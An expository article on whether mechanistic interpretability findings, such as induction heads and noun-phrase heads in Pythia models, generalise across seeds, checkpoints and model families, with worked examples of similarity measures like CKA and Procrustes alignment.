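# Generalisation of interpretability findings across model instances and checkpoints

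## What does it mean for a finding to hold beyond the model it was found in?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Developers design the training process, which then forms the network's internal mechanisms. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers in almost all cases do not understand these mechanisms. Interpretability researchers therefore study the parts of trained networks, and have identified, for instance, parts that detect curves in photographs and parts that copy a word from earlier in a text.

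Every interpretability finding comes from a particular network, but researchers rarely care about that network alone. Someone who locates a mechanism in a small public language model usually hopes to have learned something about language models more broadly, including larger ones that nobody has examined and future ones that nobody has trained. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on exactly what the finding claims and how the unexamined model is related to the examined one.

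### A model and its relatives

Pythia-14M is a very small language model from the research group EleutherAI. Its public description, *Pythia-14M*, lists six layers, four attention heads per layer, a width of 128, and 14,067,712 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. All but 1,189,888 of these parameters are in the tables that turn words into vectors and back again. EleutherAI trained the model on the Pile, a large public collection of English text, in 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, or roughly 300 billion tokens in all (a token is a word or a piece of a word).

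A *model instance* is one trained network. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), the cognitive scientist Sean Trott defines an instance $m_{A,\theta,D}$ by its architecture $A$, initial parameters $\theta$, and training dataset $D$. Changing any of these gives a different instance. Two instances can share a name. Until 27 February 2026, the download page for Pythia-14M held a different network, which EleutherAI had trained on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. Two researchers who loaded "Pythia-14M", one before that date and one after, could have studied different instances without noticing.

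A random-number generator sets a model's initial parameters, and the *seed* is the number that starts the generator. The seed often determines the order of the training data too. "Another seed" is shorthand for the same recipe run again from a different starting number. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) reran the recipe with nine new seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Their software shuffles documents before packing them into training sequences, so a new seed changes both the sequences and their order. To help separate the effects of data order and initial parameters, the collection described in EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* includes six further runs at 160 million parameters, three that vary only the data order and three that vary only the initial parameters.

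A *checkpoint* is a copy of the parameters at one moment of one training run. Pythia-14M has 154 of them: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and one from every thousandth step after that.

Developers also release families of models that share a design and most of a recipe. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the *Pythia* family for research, originally in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and trained every size on the same data in the same order. They added Pythia-14M later because interpretability researchers wanted a smaller model. Finally, a *version* is a model made from an existing one by fine-tuning it (training it further on other text), storing its parameters at lower precision, or making a similar update. All the models that descend from one set of trained parameters form a *lineage*. A chatbot that a hobbyist fine-tunes from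 Pythia-14M belongs to its lineage despite the different training data, but another seed of Pythia-14M trained with the same recipe does not.

### What the findings are about

Pythia-14M is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector called the *residual stream*, which in Pythia-14M is a list of 128 numbers. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that carries information between layers and does no processing itself.

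Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which move information from one token's stream to another's. In "the quick brown fox", a head might move information from "brown" to "fox". A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A much-studied example is the induction circuit, which predicts that the current token will be followed by the same token as last time. An early head attends from each token to the one before it, and a later head uses the result to find what followed the current token when it last appeared.

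A single head or neuron often has several unrelated roles, which makes it an awkward unit of study. Many findings therefore concern *directions* in the space of activations, the vectors that a network computes as it runs. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads some property from the activations; van der Wal and colleagues trained probes to recover parts of speech and named entities. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction has one meaning. Each of these tools depends on the coordinate system of one model's activations, which limits its use on other models.

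### The noun-phrase heads

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a paper about how a model ties modifiers to nouns, such as "quick" and "brown" to "fox" and "lazy" to "dog" in "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog". The researchers examine the attention heads of Pythia-14M and report two "noun phrase heads", heads 1 and 2 in layer 4. Trott then asks, as a reviewer of the paper, what anybody should expect of a model that the researchers did not examine.

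Researchers should not expect a head to have the same number in a model trained from another seed. The heads of a layer run in parallel, and the layer adds up their outputs. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, the layer contributes $\sum_i W_O^{h_i} r^{h_i}$ to the residual stream, where $r^{h_i}$ is the result that head $h_i$ computes and $W_O^{h_i}$ is the matrix that writes it into the stream. Because the order of the terms does not affect the sum, the four heads in each layer can be numbered in 24 ways. Pythia-14M has six layers, so its heads can be numbered in $24^6$, or about 191 million, ways with exactly the same behaviour. In the standard architecture, head 2 is no closer to head 1 than head 4 is, and random initialisation does not favour one number over another. If another seed also produced exactly two noun-phrase heads in layer 4, they would be numbered 1 and 2 by chance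 in about one run out of six.

Layer numbers are different because each layer works on what the earlier layers have written, so swapping two layers would change the computation. A finding about "layer 4" could therefore carry over to another model, but the label becomes ambiguous if that model is deeper. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the counterpart of layer 4 in a six-layer model might be layer 4 or layer 16.

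Broader claims might hold in other models even if the head numbers differ. Other models may also have heads that do this job. Those heads may form after a similar amount of training, sit at a similar depth, take their input from similar simpler heads, or correspond to similar regions in the space of possible weights. Trott calls such respects *axes of correspondence*. Each claim can hold for another seed of Pythia-14M and fail for Pythia-70M, or hold for both and fail for a model of a language other than English. Even the weakest claim, that other models have such heads, is open to doubt, because a network doesn't have to use attention heads to solve this problem. Another model might keep track of noun phrases with its feed-forward blocks, the other main component of each layer.

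### Samples, populations and reference classes

Whether the imaginary paper has a problem depends on its aim. Psychologists have long distinguished *idiographic* research, which describes an individual case, from *nomothetic* research, which looks for general laws. If the aim is to describe Pythia-14M, then "layer 4, heads 1 and 2" is a complete and useful answer, and an engineer who wants to switch those heads off needs nothing more. But almost nothing in that answer can be applied to other models, so it is of little use if the aim is to learn about language models in general. Trott argues that interpretability's aims are mostly nomothetic, though not everyone agrees that they should be.

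Nomothetic research draws conclusions about a population from a sample. A psychologist studying memory, for example, tests some people to learn about humans in general. The less representative the sample, the weaker the inference, and psychology has struggled with this because it relied for decades on English speakers from rich Western countries. Interpretability is in a worse position because its samples often consist of one model and its population is unclear. The population might be every language model in use today or every model that somebody could train. Trott adds that the public models are a poor sample of the possible ones, since developers built most of them for particular research or commercial purposes, not to cover the range of what could exist.

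It helps to attach to each finding a *reference class*, the set of model instances to which the finding is supposed to apply. "Other seeds of Pythia-14M" is a narrow class and "transformer language models" is a very wide one. Two models can share a class for one finding but not for another. For example, they might develop a given type of head at the same point in training but in quite different layers. Testing a large number of models does not by itself justify a wide class. The ten runs of Pythia-14M, the original and nine more, are a decent sample of what that recipe produces, but they amount to close to a single example of language models in general. Van der Wal and colleagues warn that conclusions from a single training run may mislead even within one recipe.

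For his own experiments, Trott chose an easy class of models, different seeds of four Pythia sizes, and a very simple kind of attention head. He reasoned that if findings can realistically generalise anywhere, they should do so there. That is a sensible place to start, but success there doesn't test whether findings generalise across wider classes of models.

### The universality hypothesis

The boldest general law proposed is *universality*, the last of three claims in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The first two claims are that networks consist of features, meaning directions in activation space that correspond to understandable properties of the input, and that weights connect these features into circuits. *Zoom In* presents all three claims as speculative and compares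 them with the three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, of which two still stand and the third turned out to be badly wrong.

Their evidence concerned two kinds of neuron. Curve detectors respond to a curved edge at a particular angle. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, a pattern that often marks the boundary of an object. They found both kinds in four architectures, and saw a couple of low-level features recur in networks trained on pictures of places instead of the usual ImageNet photographs. They described this evidence as "anecdotal" and left open whether simple visual features are typical or exceptional in recurring across networks.

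They said that convincing them would require carefully characterising several features, showing that those same features form in many models, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. Finding two neurons in different networks that respond to many of the same pictures is not enough, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would do that too.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) had asked this question five years earlier about a much narrower class of networks. They trained four networks with the same architecture on the same photographs, each from different random initial parameters. The four were almost equally accurate, at between 58.65% and 58.84%. They then recorded how strongly each unit responded across a large set of images and looked for its best-correlated partner in another network. In the first layer,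 the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. Some features appeared in both networks, while others had no single counterpart. Groups of units could span a similar space even where the individual units differed. Li, Yosinski and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent faces and another five, so a one-to-one match would leave one unit without a partner.

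So the answer was already mixed for networks that differed only in their initial weights. The universality claim allows for this because it does not specify how many features must recur, or in which models. This makes the claim hard to refute, and finding one curve detector in several models does little to confirm it. Olah and colleagues write that if universality holds in a strong form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features, but if it is mostly false, they would have to study a handful of important models and hope that those stop changing every year.

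### Three meanings of "transfer"

Researchers who test such claims often ask whether a finding *transfers* to another model, and they use the word for three different things.

*Unchanged reuse* means applying a probe, dictionary or steering vector from one model to another with no adjustment, which is a severe test. A direction from Pythia-14M has 128 entries, so it cannot be applied to the activations of Pythia-70M, which have 512. Two seeds of Pythia-14M have activations of the same size, but their coordinates need not match. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing what the model does (they set aside a normalisation step). The 57th number in the stream therefore has no fixed meaning across training runs. Unchanged reuse is more likely to work within a lineage, where the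 second model starts from the first model's trained parameters and inherits its coordinates.

*Reuse through a map* means fitting a transformation between the activations of two models and using it to convert a tool from one model to the other. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives different rules for converting steering vectors and probes when the map is linear. Suppose model B's activations are roughly $M_{A\to B}\,h_A + b$, where $h_A$ is the matching activation in model A. A steering vector $\delta$ is the difference between two activations, so the constant $b$ cancels and the vector for B is $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$. A probe $w_A$ turns an activation into a score, $w_A^{\top} h_A$. Applying it to B requires expressing $h_A$ in terms of $h_B$, which takes a map fitted in the other direction, $M_{B\to A}$. Substitution gives $w_A^{\top} M_{B\to A}\,h_B$ plus a constant,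 so the probe for B is $M_{B\to A}^{\top}\,w_A$. When the two models differ in width, neither map is the inverse of the other. The two rules agree if the map is a rotation.

*Recovery* is the share of the effect of the target model's own tool that a mapped tool reproduces. If B's own steering vector shifts a behaviour by 40 points and the mapped vector shifts it by 30, recovery is 75%. Such a success is informative when the texts used to fit the map are unrelated to the concept, because the map then cannot have been fitted to the concept itself. It still does not show that the two models represent the concept identically.

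*Rediscovery* means running the same method again on the second model and finding the same kind of mechanism. Only a description of what to look for is carried over from the first model, not any numbers. The comparisons by Li and colleagues and by Olah and colleagues are both examples, and a search for noun-phrase heads in Pythia-70M would be another. Rediscovery is the least strict of the three and saves the least work, because someone has to repeat the investigation.

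Results that seem to conflict often concern different meanings of "generalise". Suppose a copy of Pythia-14M has its residual stream rotated at random, along with all the matrices around it. The copy gives the same output as the original for every input and has the same mechanisms. A probe from the original will usually fail on the copy, because the probe's 128 numbers now point in an irrelevant direction. The probe works as well as before once a map is fitted between the two networks, which here only has to undo the rotation. A fresh search also finds every head in its old place. One team could correctly report that probes do not transfer between these networks if it tested them unchanged, and another that they transfer perfectly if it fitted a map first. With real pairs of models, the map can fail too. Two networks may both have noun-phrase heads while no linear map aligns the directions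 those heads write to, and then only a fresh search succeeds.

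## When do two models have the same mechanism?

Researchers who search a second model afresh for a mechanism can succeed only if they know what would count as the same mechanism there. They can't match mechanisms by head number, so they need other criteria. Neuroscientists have a similar problem because no two brains are alike, and Trott cites work by Prinz and colleagues from 2004 as evidence that the mechanisms of biological networks vary. Neuroscientists still make general claims about types of cell, comparing cells by the genes they express, their apparent function, the timing of their activity and their connections. Trott proposes his five axes of correspondence as counterparts for artificial neural networks.

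### The five axes

Trott gives a template claim for each axis. For function, he also suggests a test, knocking the components out of each model to see whether behaviour changes in the same way. The other claims have fairly natural tests too.

| Axis | What has to match | Form of the claim | Measurement that would confirm or refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job the components do | Heads that do X exist in all these models | Remove the heads from each model and compare the effects |
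| Developmental | The point in training when they form | Heads that do X appear after about 2 billion tokens | Score the heads at successive checkpoints |
| Positional | The layer, as a number or as a share of total depth | Heads that do X sit halfway up the model | Locate the heads in models of different depths |
| Relational | Their connections to other components | Heads that do X come in the layer after heads that do Y | Trace which earlier outputs the heads read, and cut those connections |
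| Configurational | A region or pattern in the space of weights or activations | Heads that do X occupy the same region of weight space | Express the weights of each model in comparable coordinates and compare them |

Some of these tests are much harder than others. Testing a functional claim requires an intervention, because a head may always attend to the preceding token without the model using the result. Testing a developmental claim requires checkpoints, which most developers do not release. A configurational claim is hard even to state, because it requires coordinates that stay the same when the heads are renumbered or the residual stream is rotated.

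Two models that match on one axis may not match on another. For example, Trott found that Pythia's heads that attend to the previous token were more consistent in when they formed during training than in where they formed in the network.

### How an induction head works

Induction heads are the best test case for the axes because researchers have studied them in many models. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" later appears again, a model with an induction circuit will favour "Dursley" as the next word (treating each word as one token).

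The circuit's early head, called a *previous-token head*, writes each token's identity into the residual stream at the next position. The position of "Dursley" therefore records that the previous token was "Mrs". When the current token is "Mrs" again, the induction head, in a later layer, compares it with the previous token recorded at each earlier position. It finds a match at "Dursley", attends there and copies that token, which raises the model's score for "Dursley" as the next token. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

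The induction circuit normally needs two layers, because an attention score depends only on the information at the two positions. Before any other head has run, the position of "Dursley" contains no information about the word before it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues found no induction heads in ordinary one-layer transformers (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022).

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time (*prefix matching*), and its output must raise the score of the token it attends to (*copying*). Using random tokens rules out heads that merely pick plausible words. They leave the previous-token head out of the definition. They chose a behavioural definition because weights are much harder to analyse in large models, and this choice matters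 for comparing models.

### Induction heads on each axis

**Function.** Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and found induction heads in every size with more than one layer. They measured in-context learning, roughly the ability to use earlier text, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models without feed-forward blocks, removing heads one at a time suggested that nearly all of this ability comes from the induction heads. The researchers did not remove heads from their full-scale models, so the evidence there is mostly correlational.

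*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence at intermediate sizes. The researchers set the output of every induction head to zero in models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, then asked the models to predict artificial token sequences. The two smaller models fell to chance and the largest did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference. This is decent support for a functional claim across those sizes, at least for this kind of task.

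Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in models with more than 16 layers that pass the prefix-matching test but *lower* the score of the token they attend to. They don't meet the definition of an induction head, but a search based only on attention patterns would count them.

Induction heads formed abruptly in the models Olsson and colleagues studied, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens (1 to 3 billion for the small models, by their estimate). In-context learning improved sharply in the same window, and the training loss showed a small bump. The models also got worse at some predictions, such as the first "Mrs Potter" after two occurrences of "Mrs Dursley".

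The agreement between sizes is striking, but the measurement is coarse. The full-scale models have only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, at doubling intervals, so a window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens contains only about one checkpoint. Each model was also trained only once, and models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order, so the study provides little evidence about whether another seed would keep the same schedule. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) still described the diversity of induction heads and the way they emerge as relatively unknown.

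*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) partly explains why tokens should be the unit of training time. It found that the samples with a strong influence on induction heads were spread evenly through training, with no cluster at the transition. The heads still developed when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in the 100-step window where they normally emerge. The paper concludes that the heads form once training passes a threshold number of tokens, regardless of which samples are used. If that holds widely, two models trained on different data could still be compared by token count.

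Timing can also help to show cause. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, removing a head from a finished model shows that the model needs it at that checkpoint, which falls short of showing that the head's formation produced the ability. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture. An attention head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier one, and they let each head blend neighbouring keys:

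$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned number, and $\sigma$ keeps the blending weight between 0 and 1. The key for "Dursley" can then include information about "Mrs" without an earlier head. With this change, one-layer models went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it sooner than usual.

Trott claims that induction heads have similar relative positions across models. The architecture guarantees part of this, since in a standard transformer an induction head has to come after the head whose output it relies on. Beyond that, the claim can only hold loosely. Olsson and colleagues describe two induction heads in their 40-layer model, one in layer 7 that also helps with translation and one in layer 21 that copies text literally. A researcher who knew that a deep model had induction heads would still not know which layer to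 examine.

**Relations.** Trott counts this axis as satisfied by definition, because an induction circuit consists of an induction head and a previous-token head. But the behavioural definition doesn't require that pairing, and Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a different one in GPT-2, in which the earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies its *position*. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained could not do this, because they do not add positions to the residual stream. The one-layer models with blended keys are another exception, since they have no earlier head. The relational claim is therefore an empirical one that holds for many models with induction heads, but not all.

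**Configuration.** In a footnote to his essay, Trott writes that he knows of no work on this axis for induction heads, and adds that he may have missed some. Work from around the same time has begun to fill the gap. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial task, matching items to labels. They then expressed its weights in terms of the model's own token and position vectors. If $p_i$ is the vector for position $i$, the entry

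$$(W_K\,p_i)^{\top}\,W_Q\,p_j$$

gives the first-layer attention score between positions $i$ and $j$. The large entries all lay just off the diagonal, which means that each position attends to the one before. These numbers stay the same if someone rotates the residual stream, because the position vectors and the matrices rotate together. They are thus the kind of coordinates that a configurational claim needs.

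Muşat and colleagues analysed a simplified model with $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the length of an item's vector. They proved that 19 numbers describe its weights throughout training, whatever the size of $D$. In experiments, only three of the 19 grew large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the query attend to the matching label, and one outputs that label. Together they form an induction head. When the researchers trained only those three, the head formed slightly sooner. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every update uses the whole data distribution, and that the data look the same after a rotation. None of these assumptions is true of ordinary training.

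In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to more layers, more heads and a broader class of artificial tasks. They proved that a model whose weights start in a certain low-dimensional region stays there. Experiments suggest, but do not prove, that models starting elsewhere move towards it. They also used the region's coordinates to detect which circuits a trained model had learned. Where several circuits could solve a task, the initial weights determined which one the model learned, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes. The core analysis leaves out feed-forward blocks, so it remains open whether induction heads in full language models share a region. But if initial weights do determine which circuit a model learns, two seeds of one recipe could end up in different parts of the region with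 different circuits.

### Strong and weak universality

Numerical similarity scores can mislead when two networks learn similar features in different ways. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied this kind of variation in networks small enough to analyse completely. Instead of relying on similarity scores, they worked out the algorithm first and then checked each network for it.

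Their task was *group composition*. A group is a set of operations in which doing one operation and then another always has the same result as a single operation in the set. One example is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two operations, $a$ and $b$, and has to output the single operation $c = ab$.

Mathematicians can describe a group by assigning a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each operation so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining operations, $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. Such an assignment is called a *representation*. The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues report has three steps:

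1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. Score each candidate answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})$.

The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when $c = ab$. Adding hours on an $n$-hour clock is a simple case. Hour $a$ becomes a rotation by $2\pi ka/n$, and the score is $2\cos\!\left(2\pi k(a+b-c)/n\right)$, which peaks when $c$ is the correct sum. Different choices of the whole number $k$ give different representations, and a network can use several at once and add their scores.

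In their main network, trained on rearrangements of five objects, they found a one-dimensional representation called *sign*, which records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and a four-dimensional one called *standard*. Of the 128 hidden neurons, 7 were used for *sign*, 119 for *standard*, and 2 were always off. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that carried the standard representation of $ab$ raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

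They then trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and reported finding the same algorithm in all of them. The representations each network used explained at least 93% of the variance in its input and output matrices, averaged over seeds. But the choice of representations varied. Over 50 seeds of the main network, sign and standard were the most common, and three others appeared less often. The six-dimensional representation never appeared, although with only 50 runs its true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The number of representations and the order in which they formed also varied, except that sign consistently formed first.

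The networks only roughly followed the preference for simple representations that Chughtai and colleagues had expected. They often learned representations with more dimensions than they needed. They also preferred the standard representation to another of the same dimension that performs better for the same total size of weights. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the simpler architecture, despite having more parameters.

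Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis. *Strong universality* is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. *Weak universality* is the claim that models share common principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They take their results as evidence for the weak form and against the strong one.

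This result is more useful than "mixed evidence" suggests. Someone who had studied only the main network could not say which representations another seed would use, but if they knew the algorithm, they could list every representation that seed might use and check for each. The list applies across networks, as does some idea of how often they use each representation. Chughtai and colleagues could write the list because mathematicians had already classified the representations of these groups. Nobody has a comparable list for what language models learn from text.

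### Is function enough?

One objection is that most of the axes are irrelevant, because components that do the same job in two models are the same mechanism regardless of when they formed or in which layer. Trott agrees that function is probably the only axis on which two circuits *must* match to count as doing the same thing, but argues that the others are still informative. For example, if the same circuit forms earlier in larger models, that may help explain how size affects training. Agreement on several axes should also raise confidence that two circuits are the same, since a superficial resemblance would be less likely to extend to all of them.

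GPT-2 and the models of Olsson and colleagues both have heads that meet the behavioural definition of an induction head, but there are two kinds of induction circuit, and the same intervention may not work on both. Suppose an engineer tries to stop a model from repeating names in its input by disabling the previous-token heads. This should work if the induction heads read the information that those heads write, but it would not affect the induction heads in a model that relied entirely on copied positions. Evidence of function is therefore enough to support the claim that a model can do induction, but not a claim about how to interfere with it, which is often what interpretability researchers want.

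Modular addition, the clock arithmetic above, is a similar example in smaller networks. Researchers call the rotation method the Clock algorithm. The network turns both inputs into rotations, adds the rotations, and rotates back by each candidate answer, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes. But *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks with a similar structure tend to learn a qualitatively different algorithm, called Pizza, and sometimes learn more complicated ones. When the researchers varied network width and attention strength, the learned algorithm switched sharply between Clock and Pizza. All these networks are trained to compute the same sums, so comparing their outputs alone would not distinguish them. The result also complicates weak universality, because the algorithm varies as well as the features.

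*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm when described more abstractly. It compares both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how several remainders together can identify a number. For instance, the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 identify any number from 0 to 11. The networks do something similar but approximate. In one Pizza network that adds modulo 59, a cluster of neurons responds at intervals of about 3.93, so a neuron that is active for some number is also active for the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Each cluster narrows down the answer differently, and the network adds their contributions. A Clock network shows the same pattern.

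Two models can have the same mechanism at one level of description and different mechanisms at another. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses David Marr's (1982) three levels of analysis. The computational level is what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level is how the hardware carries them out. Clock and Pizza networks match at the computational level because both perform modular addition. Whether they match at the algorithmic level depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. More abstract descriptions tend to hold for more models but are less useful for predicting the effect of changing a particular neuron.

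Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a model. It is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs, and *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. An explanation carried from one model to another can be faithful in the first way but not the second. For example, the previous-token account of induction would correctly predict that a head in GPT-2 copies "Dursley" after "Mrs". If that head works from copied positions, though, the account would be wrong about what the earlier head attends to.

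## How can the similarity of two models' internals be measured?

Most of the comparisons so far started from a mechanism that researchers already understood, but they can also compare two models without understanding either. They run both models on the same inputs, record the activations at one layer of each, and calculate how similar the two sets are. Dozens of similarity measures exist, and they can give completely different results for the same pair of models, mainly because a difference that affects one measure may not affect another.

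### Differences that change nothing

Some differences between networks don't affect what they compute. Swapping two hidden neurons in a feed-forward block, along with the weights into and out of each, leaves the block's output unchanged, and attention heads can be swapped in the same way. A feed-forward block with 512 hidden neurons therefore has 512! equivalent arrangements, a number with more than a thousand digits. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) uses such swaps to align one network with another before merging their weights.

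Rotating the hidden neurons, unlike rotating the residual stream, would change the output, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own value. Even in the residual stream, a rotation preserves the output only if it doesn't interfere with normalisation. Many transformers rescale the stream's vector to a standard length before passing it to a layer, and rotation doesn't affect length. But some also subtract the average of the entries, and most multiply each entry by its own learned factor. A rotation would disturb both steps, so an engineer has to fold them into the neighbouring matrices first.

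At the last step of a language model, even more changes leave the output the same. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that score each possible next token $y$ by a dot product $f(x)^\top g(y)$, where $f(x)$ is the final activation for the text $x$ and $g(y)$ is a vector for the token. Replacing $f$ with $Af$ and $g$ with $A^{-\top}g$ leaves every score the same for any invertible matrix $A$, even one that stretches some directions and shrinks others.

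Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues write in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) that a similarity measure should ignore exactly the changes that leave two representations equivalent, and that these changes depend on the context. Some researchers wanted to ignore every invertible linear change, since the next linear layer could undo it. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues objected in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that such a measure is meaningless when the activations have more dimensions than there are data points. With 100 texts and 128 dimensions, a linear map can normally turn one model's 100 activation vectors into another's exactly, so even unrelated models would get a perfect score.

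### A rotated copy

A small example shows what the main measures do. Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations, and $X$ holds its activations for four tokens, one per row. The first two tokens are nouns and the last two are verbs. A second model has the same activations rotated by 90 degrees, in $Y$:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&-1\\-2&1\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\1&2\\-1&-2\\1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

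Both are already centred, meaning that each column adds up to zero. Kornblith and colleagues proposed comparing such matrices by *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which in its usual linear form is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Here

$$X^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&16\\-4&0\end{pmatrix},\quad X^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&16\end{pmatrix}$$

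The numerator is $16^2+4^2=272$, and each factor in the denominator is $\sqrt{272}$, so CKA is 1. The same holds for any rotation $R$. *POUR* (2025) shows that CKA depends only on the table of dot products between inputs, $XX^\top$, which rotation leaves unchanged because $(XR)(XR)^\top=XX^\top$. Multiplying all activations by the same positive constant doesn't change CKA either, and the two models can have different widths.

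Suppose a probe from the first model, $w=(1,0)^\top$, returns the first coordinate and labels a token a noun if that value is positive. On $X$ it gives 2, 2, −2 and −2, and all four labels are right. On $Y$ it gives −1, 1, −1 and 1, and two of the four labels are wrong. Two models can therefore have a CKA of 1 even when a probe from one, reused unchanged, does no better than chance on the other.

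*Orthogonal Procrustes* finds the rotation or reflection that brings one set of activations as close as possible to the other:

$$R=\arg\min_{R^\top R=I}\lVert XR-Y\rVert_F=UV^\top,\qquad\text{where } X^\top Y=U\Sigma V^\top$$

The right-hand expression is the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into two orthogonal matrices and a diagonal one. In the example, $U$ is the identity, $\Sigma$ has 16 and 4 on its diagonal, and

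$$R=V^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This is the 90-degree rotation, and $XR$ equals $Y$ exactly. The converted probe is $R^\top w=(0,1)^\top$. It returns the second coordinate of $Y$, which is again 2, 2, −2 and −2, and labels every token correctly.

Procrustes alignment of real models always leaves some mismatch. *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2026) measures this mismatch by $\lVert XR-Y\rVert_F/\lVert Y\rVert_F$, which is 0 for a perfect fit. Unlike CKA, Procrustes also produces the map $R$, which researchers can then use to test a probe or steering vector.

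### Rotations or any linear map?

If researchers drop the requirement that the map be a rotation, they can fit any matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\lVert XW-Y\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert W\rVert_F^2$$

and score the fit by $R^2=1-\lVert XW-Y\rVert_F^2/\lVert Y\rVert_F^2$ (this $R^2$ is the usual share of variance explained and has nothing to do with the rotation $R$). Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives ordinary linear regression. A positive $\alpha$ penalises large weights, which *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recommends against overfitting when samples are few. The matrix doesn't have to be square, so it can connect models of different widths, such as Pythia-14M and Pythia-70M. The score can differ depending on which model predicts the other, since one may contain information that the other lacks.

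This flexibility makes a good score less informative. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) uses only orthogonal maps because a general linear map can absorb differences of scale and change how activations vary together. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) measured the effect on artificial pairs of 64-dimensional representations with a known correlation. Where the true value was 0.1, an orthogonal (Procrustes) map gave 0.093 and a full linear map gave 0.151, even though the scores came from data not used to fit either map. The artificial data suited Procrustes because the activations varied equally in every direction, so there was no stretching to correct. With real activations, the full linear map may be correcting a genuine difference.

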